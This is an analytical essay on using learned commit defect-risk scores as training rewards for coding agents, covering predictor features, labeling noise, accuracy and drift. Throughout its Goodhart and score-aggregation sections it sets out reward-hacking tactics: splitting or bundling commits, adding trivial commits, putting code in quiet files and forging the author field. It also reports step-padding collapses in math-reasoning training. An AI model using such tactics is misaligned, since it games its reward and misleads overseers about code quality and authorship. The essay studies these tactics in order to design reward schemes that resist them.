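# Using a Learned Defect-Risk Score as a Reward for Coding Agents: How It Can Be Gamed and What Limits the Damage

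## What a commit-risk score measures and why it might become a reward

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates the probability that a change to a piece of software will introduce a defect, at the time a programmer submits the change. A defect is a fault in the source code, whether or not anyone has run into it yet. Programmers submit changes in units called commits, each of which bundles edits to one or more files with a short message, an author's name and a date. The number a predictor assigns to a commit is its risk score. A commit's diff lists the lines it removes and adds. A version-control system such as Git stores every commit in order, so a team can look up who last changed any line and can undo a bad commit with a second one, called a revert.

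Audris Mockus and David Weiss modeled the risk of changes to a telephone switch in 2000. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) gave the field its present form, using more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. The aim was to direct attention to risky changes while the programmer still remembered the reasoning behind them. A manager who learns a year later that a file is fault-prone must first find out whose change caused the trouble, and by then the programmer has forgotten that reasoning. Some companies, including Meta with its Diff Risk Score, now run such systems on live code.

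A commit-risk score could also be used to train coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and submit commits on their own. Developers improve these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm shifts the agent toward the attempts with higher rewards. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over what to do next. If lower risk scores brought higher rewards, the policy would come to produce commits that score as safe. The true objective, however, is completed tasks with fewer real defects. A low risk score is a proxy reward for that objective, so training on it helps only to the extent that lower scores correspond to fewer defects in finished work.

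### Why an immediate score is attractive

Most reinforcement learning for code bases its reward on the results of running the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends execution, meaning compilation and tests, as the main reward wherever the task allows it. Tests provide immediate feedback, but only on behavior that someone thought to test. Most of the defects that trouble maintainers later are ones the tests didn't catch.

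Defects often stay in code for a long time before anyone finds and fixes them. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured the time from a defect's appearance to its fix in six large open-source projects. The median ranged from 243 days in the Go language's repository to 526 days in the interface toolkit Qt. No training run can wait that long for its rewards. *BoostAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a program-repair model for 300 steps, with a batch size of 64 and four attempts per bug, and each step needed its rewards before the next could start.

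Waiting to see whether a commit causes bugs would not help during training, because the agent works on a copy of a repository, and nobody uses that copy. Nobody merges the agent's commits or files bug reports against them, so they never get a real defect label. A predictor instead estimates the risk from how similar commits fared in the past. The system described in *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) does this in 1.33 seconds per commit on an ordinary processor.

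Some evidence also suggests that a code model can be trained on feedback about defects without running its code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewards for DiffuCoder, a code model that generates text by diffusion. When the reward came from static checking, in which a tool inspects code for faults without running it, the model scored 67.1 on the HumanEval benchmark, against 53.9 with rewards from execution. The advantage was only about one point on MBPP and less than one on LiveCodeBench. However, a risk score is a statistical estimate about a commit, and much of its input is not code, whereas a static checker applies fixed rules to the code itself.

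### What goes into the score

Building a predictor requires many old commits, each described and labeled as defect-inducing or clean. Kamei and colleagues described commits using fourteen measures, which *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) still lists as the field's expert features.

| Group | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Size | LA | Lines added |
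| Size | LD | Lines deleted |
| Size | LT | Lines in the touched files before the change |
| Spread | NS | Subsystems touched (top-level directories) |
| Spread | ND | Directories touched |
| Spread | NF | Files touched |
| Spread | Entropy | How evenly the edits are spread over the files |
| Purpose | FIX | Whether the commit repairs a defect, judged from words such as "bug" or "fix" in its message |
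| File history | NDEV | Developers who changed the touched files before |
| File history | AGE | Average time since those files last changed |
| File history | NUC | Number of distinct earlier commits that last changed those files |
| Author experience | EXP | The author's earlier commits |
| Author experience | REXP | The same count, with recent commits weighted more |
| Author experience | SEXP | The author's earlier commits to the touched subsystems |

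Most of these are plain counts. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ divided by its maximum, $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of files and $p_k$ is the share of modified lines in file $k$. A commit that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46 bits, which is 0.92 after dividing by the maximum of 1.58. Only the size and spread groups describe the edit itself. The history measures depend on which files the edit changes, the experience measures depend on whose name is on the commit, and FIX depends on a few words in the commit message.

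Kamei and colleagues fed the measures into a logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_k x_k)}}$$

from the measures $x_i$ and picks the weights $b_i$ that best fit the labels. They took logarithms of everything except FIX, divided lines added and deleted by the length of the files, and dropped ND and REXP as near-duplicates of NF and EXP. They also threw away clean commits at random until the two classes were equal in number. That step helps the fit and spoils the calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a project where a fifth of commits are defect-inducing, balancing the classes multiplies the odds by four, so an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.2. Anyone who wants to use the output as a reward in units of expected defects has to undo this first.

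Later predictors take the text of the commit as input. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) groups them by the inputs they use. DeepJIT (2019) runs a convolutional neural network over the commit message and the diff. JITLine (2021) gives a random forest both the fourteen measures and the words of the code, and JIT-Fine (2022) combines the measures with a language model pretrained on code. In *CodeFlowLM* (2025), Monteiro, Cabral and Oliveira report that in their earlier experiments, combining text and measures worked best, and small open models fine-tuned on labeled commits clearly beat large commercial models that were only prompted. So even the models that use the most information about the code still take size, history and authorship as inputs.

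### Where the labels come from

Researchers have to identify the commits that introduced defects afterwards, because nobody records them at the time. They usually use a method called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ first finds commits that repair defects by searching commit messages for bug numbers or words such as "fixed", and it checks any bug number against the project's bug tracker. For each line that a repair changed, it then uses the version-control history to find the earlier commit that last changed that line. SZZ labels these earlier commits "defect-inducing" and treats all others as clean.

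The weak spot is the assumption that the last person to change a faulty line introduced the fault. Git's blame command, which does the tracing, matches only unchanged lines. If someone renames a variable in a line, blame treats the line as new and would trace a later fix to that person. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, tracked 32.5 million newly written lines in 120 TypeScript repositories and found that 19.9% of them were rewrites of earlier lines. Gurov did not study defects, and lines that need fixing may differ from the rest, but this share suggests that the problem is substantial.

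SZZ also leaves some commits that introduced defects labeled as clean. A fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check, gives it nothing to trace back. A commit whose defect nobody has found yet is also labeled clean, which is why Zeng and colleagues cut the most recent commits from their data. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects several teams' measurements of labeling errors. Herbold and colleagues found that only about half of the commits SZZ blamed for defects had introduced them. Afric and colleagues still counted 14.3% wrong labels on average after cleaning the data with a trained classifier. In more than 76,000 Linux kernel commits that developers had labeled themselves, Lyu and colleagues found that 17.47% of the fixes were "ghost commits", which SZZ cannot trace to the commit that introduced the defect.

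Reverts make a cleaner label, because a revert identifies the commit it undoes. They are also scarcer, making up about 13% of fix-related commits across the 22 C and C++ projects that Nam and colleagues mined. A revert doesn't prove there was a defect, since teams also undo commits because of a redesign or a policy. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome, partly for this reason. Nam and colleagues cut their candidates from 6,257 to 3,164, mostly because the reason for the revert was not stated clearly enough. Firms with formal incident reviews can get a better label still, because their engineers record which change caused an outage. But outages are rare, at about two per thousand diffs according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026).

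A predictor trained on noisy labels can still be useful for ordering a review queue. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Fan and colleagues in which the choice of SZZ variant made little difference to accuracy, and a study of 14 industrial projects in which models trained on SZZ labels helped reviewers. For a reward, the direction of the labeling errors matters more than their number. Random errors make the score less precise, but SZZ's errors fall on commits that rework existing lines, because SZZ attributes other people's faults to those commits. A policy rewarded for low scores would therefore have a reason, unrelated to quality, to avoid changing old code.

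### How accurate the predictors are, and how much of that is size

Kamei and colleagues' models had a recall of 64%, meaning they caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes, and a precision of 34%, meaning 34% of the changes they flagged were defect-inducing. The open-source projects averaged 9.4 changes a day, 1.9 of them defect-inducing. The model flagged 3.4 a day, of which 1.3 were right and 2.1 were false alarms. Flags that accurate are well worth a reviewer's time, but precision would be much lower for rarer events. If the same error rates held where two commits in a thousand cause an outage, simple arithmetic gives about one true case in 210 flagged commits.

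Because precision depends so much on how common defects are, researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the predictor gives a random defect-inducing commit a higher risk than a random clean one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Zeng and colleagues used AUC to compare the neural predictors DeepJIT and CC2Vec with older methods on 310,370 commits from six projects. They also tested LApredict, a deliberately simple logistic regression whose only input is the number of lines added. LApredict averaged 0.725, compared with 0.707 for DeepJIT, 0.706 for CC2Vec, and 0.673 for a logistic regression on the full set of measures. LApredict came first on four of the six projects, while the neural predictors did better on Go and the Eclipse Platform.

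When Zeng and colleagues trained the models on one set of projects and tested them on another, every competitor lost accuracy on average, while LApredict's AUC stayed the same to four decimals. This is because LApredict is a logistic regression whose only input is the line count. Any positive weight ranks commits by that count, so the training data cannot affect the order.

The same study found that the published DeepJIT program replaced each changed file with one fixed label, up to ten per commit, instead of processing the changed code. That part of its input was effectively a count of files. When Zeng and colleagues restored the real code, the AUC fell from 0.796 to 0.772 on Qt and from 0.745 to 0.715 on OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform.

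Older results also show the effect of size. Kamei and colleagues measured what share of defect-inducing changes a team would find if it reviewed changes from the highest risk score down and stopped after 20% of all modified lines. The team would find 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, which is worse than picking lines at random, probably because the highest-scoring commits are huge and use up the 20%. The share was 35% with a second model, which predicted defects per modified line and did not use lines added or deleted as inputs.

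More recent work has outperformed the line count, though size still matters. Hesamolhokama and colleagues keep a graph of a project's files, code structure and history, update it with every commit, and use it to predict defects. On 11 Apache projects, with commits processed in order as they would be in practice, the system reached an AUC of 0.809. It outperformed LApredict on 10 of the 11 by macro-F1, which averages performance over the defective and clean classes. In their motivating example, a commit moves the file `Config.java` to another package without changing its contents. The build breaks because a file outside the commit still imports the old location. Neither a measure of size nor a model that takes only the diff as input could flag that commit.

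*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to size as a predictor of risk. It describes a predictor built for Amazon's Prime Video, which freezes all deployments during live sports because a single bad change can interrupt the broadcast. The dataset has 149 risky commits, drawn from 377 incident reports, and 2,831 safe ones. The predictor uses 28 features of each commit, none of them about the author. A language model extracts most of the feature values, static analyzers count style violations, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, makes the prediction. Precision was 0.926, recall was 0.788, and the average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.846. On public data from Apache projects, the F1 was 0.771.

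Kurup and colleagues then removed groups of features. F1 dropped to 0.565 when the model used only the volume of the change (lines and chunks added or deleted, and files changed). It was 0.809 with only what they call code-level metrics and 0.848 with everything except volume, no worse than the full model. They conclude that structural complexity drives the prediction and that raw volume is noise.

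That conclusion needs some care because the code-level metrics include lines of code and the number of classes, methods and functions, so part of what replaced the size of the change is the size of the code around it. An F1 of 0.565 is also not negligible when one commit in twenty is risky, since flagging every commit would score about 0.10. A larger worry is that Kurup and colleagues split their commits at random rather than by date, and list evaluation over time as future work. A random split can put commits to the same file in both the training and test sets, and a model can then use features that describe the whole file to recognize it. A plain logistic regression in the same study reached an F1 of only 0.145, and the wide gap between it and the tree models is at least consistent with the trees having memorized files. Gurov documents the effect of such overlap in a related problem, where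 a model that predicts which lines a project will later remove reached a concordance (a measure related to AUC) of 0.71 when the data were split by file, and 0.61 under stricter separation.

Kurup and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to judge the risk directly. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six worked examples, got an F1 of 0.261 on the Prime Video data. The models they tried date from 2025, and the newer one did better than the older, so we can't infer much from this result about what a current model could do.

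The number of lines added is a strong baseline that took years to beat clearly. Richer predictors now beat it, at least on Apache projects. A reward would also need a score that stays the same when only the size or spread of a commit changes and the code does not, and none of this work shows that a predictor has this property.

### Drift

Predictors also become less accurate as the gap between the training and test periods widens, according to Zeng and colleagues' summary of McIntosh and Kamei's study of 37,524 changes to Qt and OpenStack. As a project's architecture, staff and habits change, weights fitted to one year's changes fit the next year's less well. Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it needs labels, and Monteiro and colleagues cite labeling delays from a few days to more than 11 years. Their system repeatedly fine-tunes a language model as labels arrive. On a measure that combines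 accuracy on defective and clean commits, it scores up to 68% higher than an earlier method that retrains in batches.

In ordinary use, the drift comes from people who mostly ignore the score. A policy in training would add its own drift, and faster, because each update moves its commits toward whatever scored well. The predictor would then be scoring kinds of commits that were rare in its training data, and none of them would be labeled before the run ended. Whether predictors work on machine-written commits even without that pressure is an open question. Kurup and colleagues argue that theirs should, since complexity and style violations are properties of the change regardless of who wrote it, but they did not test this.

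### Goodhart's law in four forms

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and a commit-risk reward is open to each. The examples that follow are inferred from the predictors' inputs, and nobody has observed them in a training run.

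The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose an agent writes sixteen patches for the same task and a program keeps the one with the lowest score. That patch wins partly because it is safer and partly because the predictor underestimated its risk. If the score equals the true risk plus an independent error, and the risk and error are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of the apparent improvement is real. More selection still reduces defects, but only by a fixed fraction of the improvement in the score.

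In the extremal form, optimization pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, Mockus and Weiss found that experienced programmers cause fewer defects, so a regression fitted to human careers will usually give author experience (EXP) a negative weight. An agent that commits hundreds of times a day under one account will exceed the commit count of the most senior human in the data within months, and its predicted risk will keep falling with the logarithm of that count. The data provide no evidence that a program's ten-thousandth commit is safer than its hundredth.

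The causal form arises when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure does not change the goal. In the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, changes were less risky when the files had been left alone for longer, which the AGE measure captures. Such files are presumably quiet because they are simple or finished. An agent that puts its new function into a quiet file, rather than in the busy module where it belongs, gets a better AGE value without improving the function.

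The adversarial form requires someone with their own goal who acts on knowledge of the measure. Git lets whoever makes a commit fill in the author field, so a policy that controls this field could enter the name of the project's most senior developer and improve all three experience measures at once. It is debatable whether a policy has goals in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but even if it has none, training will make this behavior more frequent if some attempts happen to set the field this way and receive a higher reward.

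The forms need different remedies. Better labels and a more accurate predictor reduce the regressional loss, and limiting how far the policy can move helps with the extremal one. These remedies do little to stop an agent from lowering its score with a quiet file or a false name, because the historical data can fully support the prediction in those cases.

### No published run has trained on such a score

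As of early December 2026, no published training run appears to have used a commit-risk predictor as the reward, though a company may have done so without publishing it. The survey by Masud and colleagues sorts rewards into execution, coverage, similarity to a reference, retrieval quality and learned preference, and its overview of ten families of software tasks does not list predicted defect risk. Work from 2026 comes closer but does not use a commit-risk predictor as the reward. Claims about what such a reward would do therefore rest on the inputs that predictors respond to, arithmetic, experiments with other learned rewards, and reports from firms that use risk scores for review.

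*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) trains a model to repair code with a penalty on the size of the edit. The penalty applies only to correct repairs, and only once enough of the attempts at a given bug are correct. It is calculated by a formula and doesn't predict defects, but it encourages smaller edits, as would a reward based on a risk score dominated by lines added.

Li and colleagues go further and use a learned scorer that receives only the diff, not the bug description. They trained it to predict a target that combines whether the patch applies and what share of the tests it passes, minus a penalty for large edits. With this scorer and a second model that distributes the score over the edited lines, their system solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository issues, 22.9 points more than their starting model. A learned reward that scores diffs and penalizes large ones can evidently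 be useful in training. But this scorer's labels came from tests that ran within minutes, and it had no access to file history or author names.

The reward most similar to a commit-risk score comes from a model that detects security flaws. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide whether code contains a given type of vulnerability, and gave the policy two points whenever the answer was no. They anticipated that empty code would always count as safe, so they added a reward for staying near the length of the original model's answer. An answer between 30% shorter and 50% longer earned a point, one more than 50% shorter or longer lost two, and a further term rewarded similarity in program structure. The trained models improved by about 10% on a metric that weights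 safety by whether the code works, whereas earlier methods had lowered scores by 14% to 54%. Their detector had an easier task than a commit-risk predictor because it was given the code and the type of flaw to look for, and the flaw was either present or absent.

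## Scoring commits or whole tasks: how splitting a change raises the reward

A commit-risk predictor scores one commit at a time, but a coding agent in training earns its reward for an attempt at a whole task. An attempt may produce one commit or twenty, so the trainer needs a rule for combining the risk scores into one number. The choice of rule matters because the agent decides how to divide its work into commits. Splitting a change delivers the same final code in more, smaller commits. Each commit then has fewer lines, and line count is a strong input to most predictors.

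Splitting a change into commits takes almost no skill. *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) collected 800 runs of consecutive commits from ten Python projects, merged each run into a single diff, and had coding agents and simple programs divide the diff into commits again. They grouped hunks, which are blocks of adjacent changed lines, and the median diff had 12 hunks in six files. One program gave every hunk its own commit. For every method except random grouping, at least 98.8% of the partial sequences of commits applied without a conflict, and a sequence that applies in full always ends in the same code. Agreement with the developers' own grouping ranged from only 0.03 to 0.46 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what chance would give. A policy could therefore split its changes freely even if a maintainer would not find the resulting commits sensible.

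### Four rules for combining the scores

Suppose a task ends in $k$ commits with risk scores $p_1, \dots, p_k$. The trainer could score the task by their mean, maximum or sum, or by the probability that at least one commit introduces a defect, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. If the scores are calibrated, the sum estimates the number of defect-inducing commits. The "at least one" formula also requires that the commits cause defects independently. For a task with a single commit, all four rules give the same number.

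The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a real project. Suppose the predictor uses only the number of changed lines, $n$, and computes the log-odds of a defect as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln(1+n).$$

An agent can deliver the same 400 lines as one commit or as eight commits of 50 lines. With $a = -4$ and $b = 0.6$, the single commit has log-odds of −0.40, a risk of 0.40, and each small commit has log-odds of −1.64, a risk of 0.16. A second predictor, with $a = -7.6$ and $b = 1.2$, gives the single commit the same risk but each small commit a risk of only 0.05.

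| Rule | One 400-line commit (either predictor) | Eight 50-line commits, $b = 0.6$ | Eight 50-line commits, $b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.30 | 0.42 |
| At least one defect | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Under the mean or the maximum, splitting lowers the predicted risk with both predictors, so a policy rewarded for low risk would have a reason to split everything. With $b = 0.6$, the sum and the "at least one" rule nearly double or triple the predicted risk of the same code when it arrives in pieces, so the policy would do better to bundle its work, including unrelated changes, into one large commit. With $b = 1.2$, the "at least one" rule favors splitting instead.

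The "at least one" rule is the correct formula for independent events, but it fails here because of the probabilities that go into it. A regression learns the risk of a 50-line commit from the 50-line commits in a project's history, most of which were small, self-contained jobs. One eighth of a 400-line feature is a different kind of commit, and its defects are unlikely to be independent of those in the other seven pieces. The predictor therefore assigns two risks to the same code, 0.40 and 0.76, and a policy can choose between them by deciding whether to split the change.

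An agent can also lower the mean without splitting the change, by adding trivial commits. With the first predictor, a one-line commit has a risk of about 0.03, so adding nine of them after the 400-line commit lowers the mean from 0.40 to 0.06. Weighting each commit by its number of lines prevents this, since the weighted mean falls only to 0.39, but the agent can still lower the weighted mean by splitting the change into equal pieces.

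The sign of the reward also matters. A trainer might instead reward safety by giving each commit $1 - p$ points. If these points are summed, the single commit earns 0.60 and the eight small ones earn 6.70 in total. Each additional commit then adds nearly a full point, even if it does nothing.

### When splitting pays under a sum

For small risks the effect of splitting on the sum has a simple form. When $p$ is small, it is close to the odds $p/(1-p)$, and for commits of more than a few lines $1+n$ is close to $n$. The risk is then approximately

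$$p \approx e^{a} n^{b}.$$

Cutting the change into $k$ equal pieces gives a summed risk of

$$k\,e^{a}\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{b} = k^{\,1-b}\,e^{a}n^{b},$$

which is $k^{1-b}$ times the risk of the undivided commit. Splitting lowers the sum only if $b$ is greater than 1, meaning that risk grows faster than size. If $b$ is less than 1, bundling lowers it. The "at least one" rule behaves the same way as long as the total risk is small, because the chance of two defects at once is then negligible.

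The threshold for $b$ is higher when the risk is higher. In the table, the sum rises slightly from 0.40 to 0.42 even though $b$ is 1.2, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and the large commit's probability is therefore well below its odds. At that risk, splitting the change into eight lowers the sum only if $b$ is above about 1.23, and the "at least one" figure only if $b$ is above about 1.12. With $a = -10$ and $b = 1.2$, the single commit has a risk of only 0.057, and splitting it into eight lowers the sum to 0.040, close to what the approximation predicts.

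When $b$ is above 1, there is also a best size for the pieces. At low risk, the sum for pieces of $m$ lines is proportional to $(1+m)^b/m$, which is smallest at $m = 1/(b-1)$. For $b = 1.2$ that is five lines, so an optimal policy would split the 400-line change into 80 commits.

Research on review effort suggests that $b$ is usually below 1. If so, small commits carry more risk per line than large ones, and a reviewer who can read only a fixed number of lines should start with the small ones. This fits the poor results that Kamei and colleagues got when they reviewed the highest-scoring commits first. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) describes how Yang and colleagues ranked changes by simple measures, with the smallest values first. When reviewers could inspect only 20% of the code, many of these rankings found more defect-inducing changes than trained predictors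 did. A trainer who chose the sum should therefore expect bundling more often than splitting, but would have to estimate $b$ for the predictor in use. A neural predictor has no single $b$, and its response to size may vary with the kind of change.

A trainer could try to cancel the gain from splitting by raising each score to the power $1/b$ before summing. At low risk, each term is then proportional to the number of lines, so the total no longer depends on how the change is split. However, if the predictor uses only size, the result is a fixed penalty per line of code, which a trainer could impose without a predictor.

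A policy can gain more from choosing where to split a change when the predictor uses more inputs. A commit that touches one file has the lowest possible value on every measure of spread, so splitting a change by file would lower those measures as well as the line count. If the predictor treats recently changed files as riskier, the policy gains less from splitting one file's changes across commits. Each extra commit also adds to the author's experience count. These incentives follow from how the measures are defined, but no one has tested them in a training run.

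Other software metrics have the same weakness. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues about training the coding company Cursor's own model, illustrates reward hacking with a model that splits code into artificially small functions to game a complexity metric. The post does not report this as an actual incident. If such a metric takes the average or the worst value over all functions, tiny functions lower it for the same reason that tiny commits lower the mean or maximum risk.

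### What happened when models earned rewards for each step

The most closely related experiments are in mathematical reasoning, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution. The solver controls how many steps it writes, much as a coding agent controls how many commits it makes.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a reward for correct final answers plus the sum of its scores for each reasoning step. Most steps earned positive scores, including useless ones. The model began to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.90% before this training to 11.16% after one pass through the training data, while a model rewarded only for correct answers reached 30.58%. A reward of $1 - p$ per commit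 would likewise encourage an agent to split a change into many commits, because each commit adds a positive amount to the total.

Two changes to the reward prevented the collapse. The first subtracted a threshold from each step score and capped the result at zero, so that no step could raise the total. The second rewarded each step with the difference between neighboring step scores. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are added, so the total depends on a single step score however many steps there are. Accuracy was 30.30% with the cap, 30.68% with the differences and 31.44% with both. Dividing by length was less reliable. When the researchers padded correct solutions by repeating the last sentence, a length-normalized reward scored the padded version higher than the original after enough repetitions.

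*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores and with their minimum, which corresponds to scoring a task by its riskiest commit. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25 because the model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the average score over five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3. But at about step 270 the model began to exploit this reward too, producing empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you."

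One variant in the same study led the model to bundle its whole solution into a single step. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, the typical reward of other attempts, to determine whether an attempt did better than expected. In this variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward at every step, so solutions with more steps lost more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes both outcomes in the wider literature. Some models add many correct but unnecessary steps and others use extremely few, and neither improves accuracy.

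These results show that trained models do exploit the way step scores are combined, sometimes within a few dozen updates. Using the minimum step score transfers less easily to commits, where the equivalent is using the maximum risk. That would protect the reward against padding but not against splitting, because a predictor that depends on size will give each half of a risky commit a lower risk than the whole. Splitting a wrong proof step still leaves a wrong step, which a good process reward model will score low.

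People working toward a comparable target submitted larger changes instead of smaller ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a set of commits submitted for review together.) Splitting changes would have been an easy way to reach that goal, but between early 2025 and April 2026, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of commits per pull request stayed the same. He and colleagues point out that AI-written code may be wordier, which could hide some splitting, but splitting cannot have been the main source of the increase in merged pull requests.

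This is evidence about employees, who answer to colleagues and must deal with the extra reviews themselves. A policy in training faces neither pressure unless the trainer builds it into the reward.

### Does splitting a change prevent defects?

When the final code is identical, splitting it into smaller commits cannot reduce defects during training, because the same lines contain the same faults and nobody reviews the commits. A lower risk score for splitting is therefore not deserved. In practice, an agent that works in small steps and tests each one may write better code, but then the final code differs, and a score for the whole task could reflect that. Human reviewers may also find more faults in small changes before merging them.

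di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested the second possibility in a controlled experiment with 28 professional developers and graduate students. All of them reviewed the same change of about 100 lines in seven files of a small Java game, which combined a new behavior for an enemy with a refactoring (a restructuring of code that should not alter what it does). The researchers had planted three defects in it. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the two parts separately.

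| Outcome | One combined pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time in seconds | 853 | 802 | 0.66 |

Splitting reduced false alarms and had no detectable effect on the number of defects found. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Di Biase and colleagues also calculated several p-values, including the 0.03 for false alarms, without correcting for multiple tests. The original change was small, so the experiment provides little evidence about splitting a 2,000-line change.

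Other evidence suggests that review quality does fall as changes get larger. In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file of a change than in the last. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), which cites that experiment, analyzed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. The odds that a given file received any review comment fell by 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request. At that rate, the odds are about half as high in a ten-file pull request as in a two-file one.

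However, more comments were not associated with fewer bugs. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a latent bug if the next pull request to touch it changed it in a bug-fixing commit. Among files that developers touched again, the rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with twenty or more. Medium-sized pull requests thus looked safest, and the smallest looked as bad as the largest. The association is weak (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.095), and the labels depend on words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages.

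None of this shows what would happen if someone divided a ten-file change into five two-file changes, because small and large pull requests contain different kinds of work. A two-file pull request may be a hurried repair in troublesome code, which developers would soon have to repair again whatever the size of the pull request. The predictors also rely on a correlation, since commits with many lines more often introduce defects. That may be simply because large commits contain more code that could be wrong, and splitting a commit doesn't remove any of that code.

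There are other good reasons to split a change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) studied agents' pull requests on GitHub and found that nearly 40% combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the three most common reasons for rejection. Separate commits also make it easier to undo a mistake. For 151 of their diffs, Lin and colleagues could undo one proposed commit at a time and rerun the tests. Undoing the whole diff as a single commit broke 9.4% of the tests, compared with 4.3% for the commits proposed by an agent running GPT-5.4. For that agent, 92% of the test failures were specific to one commit, about the same as for the developers' original history.

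These benefits depend on splitting a change by purpose. A score that responds to size rewards an arbitrary split just as much, and may reward it more if the pieces are closer in size.

### Scoring the task-level diff

The most direct fix is to score the task-level diff, which is the net difference between the code before and after the task. In the example, the predictor then receives one 400-line change and returns 0.40 whether the agent made one commit or eight. The diff also excludes lines that the agent added and later removed.

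For this to work, the trainer also has to hold the other inputs constant for the whole task. It should measure file history and author experience at the start of the task, because the agent's intermediate commits would otherwise change them. The commit message is harder to replace because a task with several commits has several messages, but the trainer could use the original task description, which the agent did not write.

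Scoring the whole task does not rule out feedback after each commit. Let $D_j$ be the net diff after commit $j$ and $s(D_j)$ its risk score. If the agent receives $s(D_{j-1}) - s(D_j)$ after each commit, and the trainer does not discount later rewards, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl[s(D_{j-1}) - s(D_j)\bigr] = s(D_0) - s(D_k).$$

The first term is the score of an empty diff, which is the same for every attempt, and the second is the score of the finished work. This applies the idea behind the difference reward in mathematical reasoning. It rewards a commit that makes the accumulated change safer, for example by removing unnecessary code. So far this is only a derivation, and nobody has tried it with a commit-risk score.

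Examining commits together can also reveal a change that isn't visible in any one of them. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) describes developers merging classes over two commits. The detection tool found no refactoring in either commit alone, but found one when it examined both together. A predictor that treats refactorings as less risky than other edits would miss this one if it scored each commit separately.

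The main difficulty is that existing predictors were trained on commits, and a finished task is often larger than one commit. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the average run had 3.3 commits and 272 changed lines. Fitting a new predictor to finished tasks would be better than applying the old one to unusually large diffs. *Anticipating Bugs* (2025) is a precedent, because it moves defect prediction from commits to tickets, the issue-tracker entries that describe a piece of work. Its dataset derives from manually validated commit data, and its predictor combines features of the code, the developer and the text. A task with several purposes would probably still be harder to score accurately. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which commits that mixed unrelated changes raised the error of defect prediction by 5% to 200%.

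Scoring the net diff also makes the reward independent of how the policy organizes its commits. Splitting a change no longer raises the reward, but the policy has no incentive to produce a history that reviewers can follow. A trainer who wants a readable history can add a separate reward for it, or have another program divide the finished diff into commits after scoring.

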